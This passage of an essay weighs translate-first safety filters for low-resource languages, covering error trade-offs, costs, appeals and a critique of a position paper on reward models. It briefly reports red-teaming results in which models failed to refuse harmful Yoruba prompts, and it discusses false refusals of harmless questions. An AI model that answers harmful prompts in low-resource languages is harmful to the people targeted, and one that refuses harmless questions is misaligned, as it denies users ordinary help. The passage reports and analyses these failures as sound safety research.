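A better translator, which the operator pays for, can reduce both false positives and misses, but progress is uneven across languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that people rated translations from English at 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 in Hausa but only 1.0 to 2.2 in Fongbe, another West African language. Safety layers translate into English, which is probably easier. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found translation into African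 languages harder than the other tasks it tested, because a model has to write the language as well as understand it.

The best translator for one language may not be the best for another. Gemini did best in Fongbe, while human raters preferred GPT-4o in Hausa. Every automatic measure ranked Claude first in Hausa, so an operator who relied on those measures would have chosen Claude. The cost of using translation therefore includes testing with native speakers.

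Native-written examples can teach a classifier local insults and idioms that translated English lacks. Translation beat classifiers with matching training data in only three of seven comparisons. Mustafa and Wu cite rates of $19 to $54 an hour. At those rates, 5,000 examples would cost between $7,900 and $22,500 if each worker wrote 12 an hour.

Having to read and write abuse also burdens the workers. Collecting data can exploit a community in other ways, for instance if companies profit from its language and share nothing. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) recommends agreements that share the benefits and let communities allow research while prohibiting commercial use. It cites Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of their language data.

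### Separate thresholds, second checks and appeals

Separate thresholds for each language cost little to run, and they work well when translation has only shifted a language's scores. When translation has given harmless and harmful messages similar scores, someone must still decide whether writers will face more false positives or targets of abuse will get less protection.

The operator also needs labelled messages in each language. If it tests 1,000 harmless messages and picks a threshold that flags ten of them, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Publishing the thresholds and their measured error rates would let speakers of each language challenge the choice. Without publication, a separate threshold can also restrict one group, as critics say happened when Meta lowered its threshold for comments from the Palestinian territories.

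Running translation and direct classification together gives the operator two opinions on each message. Suppose each check flags 2% of harmless messages and misses 30% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent. For 100,000 messages, of which 500 are harmful, the results depend on how the operator combines them:

| Rule | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Use one check alone | 1,990 | 150 |
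| Block if either check flags the message | 3,940 | 45 |
| Block only if both checks flag it | 40 | 255 |
| Ask a reviewer when the checks disagree | 40 | 45 |

The last rule looks best, but it sends about 4,100 messages to reviewers. Moderators have described quotas of 700 to 1,000 items a day, so one person would need four to six days to review them all. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, which is unlikely at that pace and even less likely if they read only a translation. Slang may cause both automated checks to give the same wrong answer, and then no reviewer sees the message.

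Human review also takes time. A social network can hold a post for an hour, but someone asking a chatbot about a child's fever can't wait that long. For chatbots, reviewers are more useful for checking samples afterwards and correcting the threshold.

Appeals leave more of the work to users. Suppose a service with one check wrongly blocks 1,990 messages. If one writer in ten appeals and reviewers grant 90% of the appeals, the service restores 179 messages and leaves 1,811 blocked. If half the writers appealed, perhaps because the notice and form were in their own language, it would restore about 900. Each of those writers would still have lost time, and appeals don't help the targets of the 150 harmful messages the check missed, who need a way to report abuse in their own language.

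### What a million messages cost

Language model providers charge by the token, and the same text can take many more tokens in one language than in another. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found costs up to 5.6 times as high for some scripts. Newer models may split text more evenly across languages.

Suppose a message takes 50 tokens in English and 280 in a language at that upper limit. Assume also that both the translator and the guard model charge $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. These prices are invented, and the example ignores the guard's instructions and its one-word verdict:

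| Check | Tokens per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|
| English message, direct classification | 50 read | $50 |
| Other language, direct classification | 280 read | $280 |
| Other language, translate-first | 330 read, 50 written | $580 |
| Other language, both checks | 610 read, 50 written | $860 |

Translation still uses the extra tokens, because the translator has to read the original. Translating costs $300 more per million messages than direct classification. At that rate, an operator with one million messages a month would need two to six years to recover the cost of 5,000 native-written examples, while one with 20 million would need less than four months. An operator that counts only its own bills therefore has little reason to pay for native-written data in languages with few users, even if translation blocks more of those users' harmless messages.

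The operator pays these bills but can pass them on. A user with an allowance of 100,000 tokens could send 2,000 such questions in English but only 357 in the other language, not counting the answers. Developers who build on another company's model usually pay by the token, so an app for speakers of that language would cost more to run.

Users bear the delay directly. In the offline trial by Al Sahili and colleagues, the faster translation model saved about 7.5 seconds per item and cost about 0.2 cents more. Over a million items, the operator would pay about $2,000 to save users some 2,080 hours of waiting, or roughly a dollar an hour. Both the added cost and the time saved would be lower for short messages. An operator can also hide some of the delay by generating the answer while the check runs, but it then pays for answers that it never shows.

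### Whether weak protection is better than none

Translating first is most justified where there is little other protection. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Llama 3.3 70B refused none of the harmful Yoruba prompts, and attempts to obtain harmful answers from GPT-4o mini in Yoruba succeeded 41% of the time. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, concludes that safety weaknesses increase significantly in low-resource languages. Operators can add translation now, and it greatly improved detection over off-the-shelf classifiers in languages such as Ukrainian and Turkish.

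Lucas and colleagues reject this approach in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that translation is slow and expensive, removes the cultural context needed to judge harm, and gives attackers another weak point. They also object that harm is then judged in English even when nobody in the conversation speaks it. They want developers to build safety into models during pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and to let affected communities define local harms such as caste slurs. Rules on harms such as child sexual abuse material would stay universal.

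The cost argument is the weakest of these, at least for text filters, because even running both checks costs less than a tenth of a cent per message in the example above. The cultural argument has better support, including the Arabic joke and the Hausa insults that lost their meaning in translation. But many guards that work in the original language were trained on translated English examples and English categories of harm, so removing the translator wouldn't remove English standards.

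The proposed alternative would also take time to reach everyone. Lucas and colleagues suggest starting with about 20 languages in which people already use AI heavily. Speakers of smaller languages would presumably wait longer, and some of them might prefer a poor filter in the meantime. Finding out whether a translated filter would help them requires measuring its false positives and misses in their language. Lucas and colleagues sensibly want developers to report harmful answers and false refusals together for each language.

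### Whether reward models are no better than chance

In their position paper, Lucas and colleagues argue against later safety training largely because reward models are inaccurate in low-resource languages. A reward model scores possible answers, and developers train the chat model to produce answers with high scores. If the reward model picks the better of two answers only half the time, it does no better than chance, and its scores can't teach the chat model anything. Lucas and colleagues cite two studies for their claim that accuracy in these languages reaches only 49% to 50% "regardless of model scale".

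In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on machine-translated examples and tested two versions of it. The two versions averaged 49.4% and 49.9% in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian, compared with 63.3% and 65.9% in high-resource languages. This is good evidence that one reward model failed in those five languages, but it doesn't show that reward models of every size would.

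The other study, *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), doesn't show near-chance accuracy. It tested more than 20 models in 23 languages other than English. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, and GPT-4 Turbo scored above 81% in every language. But the study classes none of its languages as low-resource, so it can't show how reward models perform in Hausa or Igbo either. Lucas and colleagues say that good results on the test's low-resource languages would count against their theory, but it has none. *mR3* (2025) supports a more modest claim, that existing reward models do worse outside English.

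The position paper acknowledges that its reward-model figure rests mainly on one source and needs independent replication. It also credits Shen and colleagues with findings about GPT-5 and about harmless Javanese questions that the model refused, but their main experiments used GPT-4 and Llama 2 and tested only harmful prompts. They found that GPT-4's answers were more often irrelevant in low-resource languages, but an irrelevant answer to a harmful prompt isn't a false refusal.

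Evidence for the proposed remedy is also weaker than the paper suggests. Shen and colleagues gave the same safety training to Llama 2 and to a version with extra multilingual pre-training. The second version's rate of harmful answers was 2.4 percentage points lower in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap between them didn't shrink. Lucas and colleagues also cite a method that reduced harm by 78% to 89% and describe it as a pre-training method, but their source's title describes an "instruction finetuned" model, which suggests that the reduction came from later training.

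The refusal experiment in 12 languages supports the same conclusion. Direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use a separate reward model, sharply reduced harmful answers in Latvian and Slovenian. However, those languages have much more data than Kamba, and the training may have restored refusals that the models had learned earlier.

Lucas and colleagues' tests of guard models on 50 dialects of English also suggest that later training can help. Without extra training, Qwen3Guard was right on 82.8% of the standard American texts and 67.1% of the dialect texts on average. Training on dialect examples reduced the overall gap to at most 0.2 points, although the miss rate remained about six points higher for six dialect communities. Lucas and colleagues stress the remaining gap as evidence of a problem in pre-training, but an operator could just as reasonably stress how much the training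 narrowed the gap.

### How safety filters could serve censorship

In their position paper, Lucas and colleagues cite a finding by the advocacy group Freedom House that at least 22 countries require platforms to use automated moderation to remove disfavoured speech. They argue that a filter that can't tell political discussion from incitement in a minority language would then silence people who broke no reasonable rule, and the government could blame the technology. This argument about censorship doesn't depend on reward models. For platforms, they recommend independent audits, openness about how filters work and standards for buying them.

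Their evidence establishes the legal pressure but doesn't show that translation makes censorship worse. A more accurate filter could be even more useful to a censor. A good Quechua classifier, for example, would protect people from abuse but end the freedom that weak moderation has given some Quechua speakers. Whether those speakers were better off overall would depend on who wrote the rules and whether users could challenge a removal.
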